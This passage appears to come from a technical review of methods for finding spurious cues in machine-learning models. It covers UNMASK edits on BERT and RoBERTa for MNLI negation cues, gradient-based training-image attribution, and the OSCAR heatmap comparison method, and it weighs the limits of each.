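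| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Any of 21 negation words in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
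| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never" alone, but the detailed results give it for the 21-word rule. Either way, the ratio is a property of MNLI and doesn't depend on any model trained on it, so the evidence that BERT and RoBERTa use negation comes from the edits.

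The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, is the only one that neither model was confirmed to use. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The principle is right, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for the negation words, which counted as confirmed. The main difference is that the test had 27 edited pairs for this cue and 421 for the negation words.

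### When an edit changes the meaning

Suppose the first sentence is "Anna sometimes eats meat" and the second, which contradicts it, is "Anna never eats meat". An editor avoiding "never" might change the second sentence to "Anna rarely eats meat", which could be true. A good model should then give contradiction a lower probability, but under this test the drop would count as evidence of a shortcut.

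A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits to see how often they changed the correct label. The label stayed the same in 49 of 50 edited online comments and 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs. The five sentence pairs whose label changed were borderline cases, including a change from "never" to "rarely". This 10% rate still matters. If the probability from a model that doesn't rely on the spurious correlation fell by 70 points in one pair out of ten and stayed the same in the others, the average drop would be 7 points, about as large as the smaller effects in the table.

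RoBERTa's results make it less likely that a general change in meaning explains the effect for the three cues confirmed only in BERT. Both models received the same edited pairs, so such a change should have affected both, but RoBERTa's probabilities for these cues changed by less than three points.

An edit can also leave the cue partly in place. In one published example, the second sentence originally said that no Nepalese temples may take the pagoda form because nobody knows the style. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The rule no longer applies because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot", but both new words still express negation. If a model responds to negation in general, its output might hardly change, and the test would underestimate its dependence on negation.

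A single edit removed four of the ten cues. UNMASK usually removes all the cues in a text together, so the average for each cue can include the effects of other cues. The three measures of shared words overlap so much that they may be a single shortcut.

### A confirmed cue can still be a good reason

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The cues included lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Thirteen cues had enough examples to test, five in one collection and eight in the other, and the edits confirmed none of them. Average changes were below one point.

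The researchers expected this because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. However, the result doesn't show that BERT ignores "terrible". The edited review still had to be negative, so other words in it expressed the same opinion, and a model that uses all of them would lose little when one is removed.

In models that detect toxic comments, the edits confirmed that the models depend on all ten cues. Six involved names of religious, ethnic or other groups, which are a bad reason to call a comment toxic. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered the probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. UNMASK correctly found that the models depend on insults, but by the reasoning applied to film reviews, insults are what this task is about, so it is doubtful that they are spurious.

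A comment may also contain both a religious name and an insult, and removing both makes the name look more influential than it is. For BERT, nine of the ten cues still passed a stricter test that removed one cue at a time.

Correcting the models for the confirmed cues improved their accuracy on difficult data. With the best method for each task, BERT's accuracy rose from 52% to 65% on HANS and from 59% to 72% on the worst-performing group of comments. Earlier researchers had reached 70% on that group with labels assigned by hand.

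A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees, which is cheap compared with human annotation. However, UNMASK finds only cues that a language model proposes and a short program can detect. In the toxic comments, it recovered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, but not the groups for men and women. It can't detect topic or writing style, so it would probably miss the cue in the example of the long-winded doctor, whose style a model associates with depression.

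### Trace a prediction to training examples

Edits and highlights may not help if the problem is a missing cue. Bacha and George (2025) address this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* by applying importance scores to the training images.

Researchers trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures with sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one such picture, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers. The heatmap mainly covered the sheep, so a developer looking at it would not see why the network made the mistake.

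To find the reason, the researchers asked which training images had most influenced the prediction. For an image $z$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ shows how small changes to the model's internal numbers $\theta$ would alter the loss on that image. The method compares the directions of the gradients for a training image and a test image:

$$S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

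If $S$ is close to 1, another training step on the training image would also improve the model's answer for the test image. If $S$ is negative, the step would make that answer worse. Calculating how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image then gives a heatmap of that image rather than of the test image.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. This demonstration is clear, but only one example has been published for the case where the cue is missing.

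Bacha and George also evaluated the method on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. They added a patch to some of the dog pictures used in training, varying the share from 0% to 100%, and then tested the network on ships with the patch. As the patch became more common in training, the network more often mistook these ships for dogs, and more of the strongest highlights in the training images fell on the patch. But the patch was also in the test pictures, so an ordinary heatmap might have found it too.

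The method requires the training data and a gradient for every training example it considers, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The results also depend on the influence measure. Influence functions, an older measure, often returned unusual images with no obvious connection to the test picture. In the dog-breed study described earlier, showing people influential training pictures didn't help them tell a shortcut model from a normal one. A highlighted red square may be easier to interpret, but the researchers didn't test this with users.

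### Compare maps across many inputs

A single heatmap may highlight a watermark because the watermark is conspicuous. Comparing many heatmaps, preferably from several models, can show whether training affected what they highlight.

Hinns and Martens use a segmentation program to divide each image into named parts, such as "person" or "rock", and average the importance of each part over many images. A watermark that appears in different corners of different images therefore gets one entry in a table, whereas earlier methods that group heatmaps by shape would probably split it into several groups. The researchers compared a model trained on pictures of climbers on rock walls and divers under water with one trained on more varied scenes. The second model gave more importance to the person and generally less to rock and water. But the person still wasn't always the most important part, so the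 table alone doesn't give a clear threshold for identifying a shortcut. It also omits any part that the program doesn't recognise.

OSCAR, described earlier and published by Achara and colleagues in December 2025, compares a model's ranking of image regions with the rankings from two other models. One is an attribute model, which predicts an attribute such as sex, and the other is a balanced model. Each ranking uses a region's median rank over the test set.

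Two models of chest X-rays might rank regions similarly just because both use the lungs. OSCAR therefore uses a linear regression to predict the rankings of the reviewed model and the attribute model from the balanced model's ranking, and compares what is left over:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(R_{\text{reviewed}} - \hat R_{\text{reviewed}},\; R_{\text{attribute}} - \hat R_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

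Here $R$ is a model's ranking and $\hat R$ is the ranking predicted from the balanced model. A high value means the reviewed model departs from the balanced one in the direction of the attribute model. This should also remove much of the importance that conspicuous marks receive in every model.

In one experiment, nearly all the women in the training photographs had blond hair and nearly all the men didn't. For models that predicted hair colour, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to this pattern, the correlations fell and eventually became negative.

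A simpler check, testing whether a small classifier can predict a person's gender from a network's internal numbers, would have been misleading. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 for one biased network and 0.97 for the balanced version, so the information was available in both, but only the biased network did very badly on the exceptions.

Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the suspected regions when the model made predictions. For hair colour, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% in one network and from 17% to 38% in another. With randomly rearranged maps, it averaged 21% and 27%. The chest X-ray results were much less convincing, as worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in the other.

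OSCAR requires the two extra models and a set of images in which each region shows roughly the same part of the body or face from one image to the next. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the model uses the spurious feature. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring parts of a heatmap usually have similar scores, so the test probably overstates how certain the correlation is.

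OSCAR also produces one map for the whole dataset, which can hide cues that affect only some images. In August 2026, Achara and colleagues published a version that makes the comparison separately for each image and groups similar maps. Across five datasets, including X-rays and skin images, they report several distinct patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. A reviewer can then start with the groups that contain the most mistakes.

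In these maps, a region's contribution is the product of two leftover values, one from each model. It is positive if both models give the region more importance than predicted, but also if both give it less. For example, values of −2 and −2 contribute as much as 2 and 2. A region marked as part of the shortcut may therefore be one that both models use less than predicted.

### Where importance scores help, and what experts must decide

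A text classifier may respond to tens of thousands of words, more than anyone can edit. Importance scores are a quick way to choose what to test. They led researchers to the source tag on the horse photographs, the archive codes on the tobacco documents and the discharge words in the surgery notes, and the researchers followed up with masking and retraining. OSCAR and the method that found the red square also use importance scores.

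The list of suspected cues should draw on more than high importance scores, which can miss cues that are absent, rare or widely spread. An expert can also find cues by reviewing the words in a small decision tree, as in the human rights cases. Concept scores can add others if someone can name the concept. What the expert has to do next depends on the test.

| Test | What the expert has to decide |
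|---|---|
| Edited cue | Whether the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and how the cue came to be in the input |
| Exceptions | Whether their labels are right, and how else they differ from other examples |
| Data from another source | Whether the cue loses its link to the label there, and whether people applied the same labelling standards |
| Influential training examples | Whether what they share is part of the task or an accident of collection |
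| Compared heatmaps | Which attributes to suspect, and whether the marked regions are also relevant to the task |

Even a specialist can find it difficult to decide whether a highlighted feature is spurious. A brain region may differ between men and women and also shrink in Alzheimer's disease. If a model gives that region unusual importance, a neurologist can say that the model may be responding to either sex or disease, but finding out which requires testing it on a group of patients in whom the two are uncorrelated.
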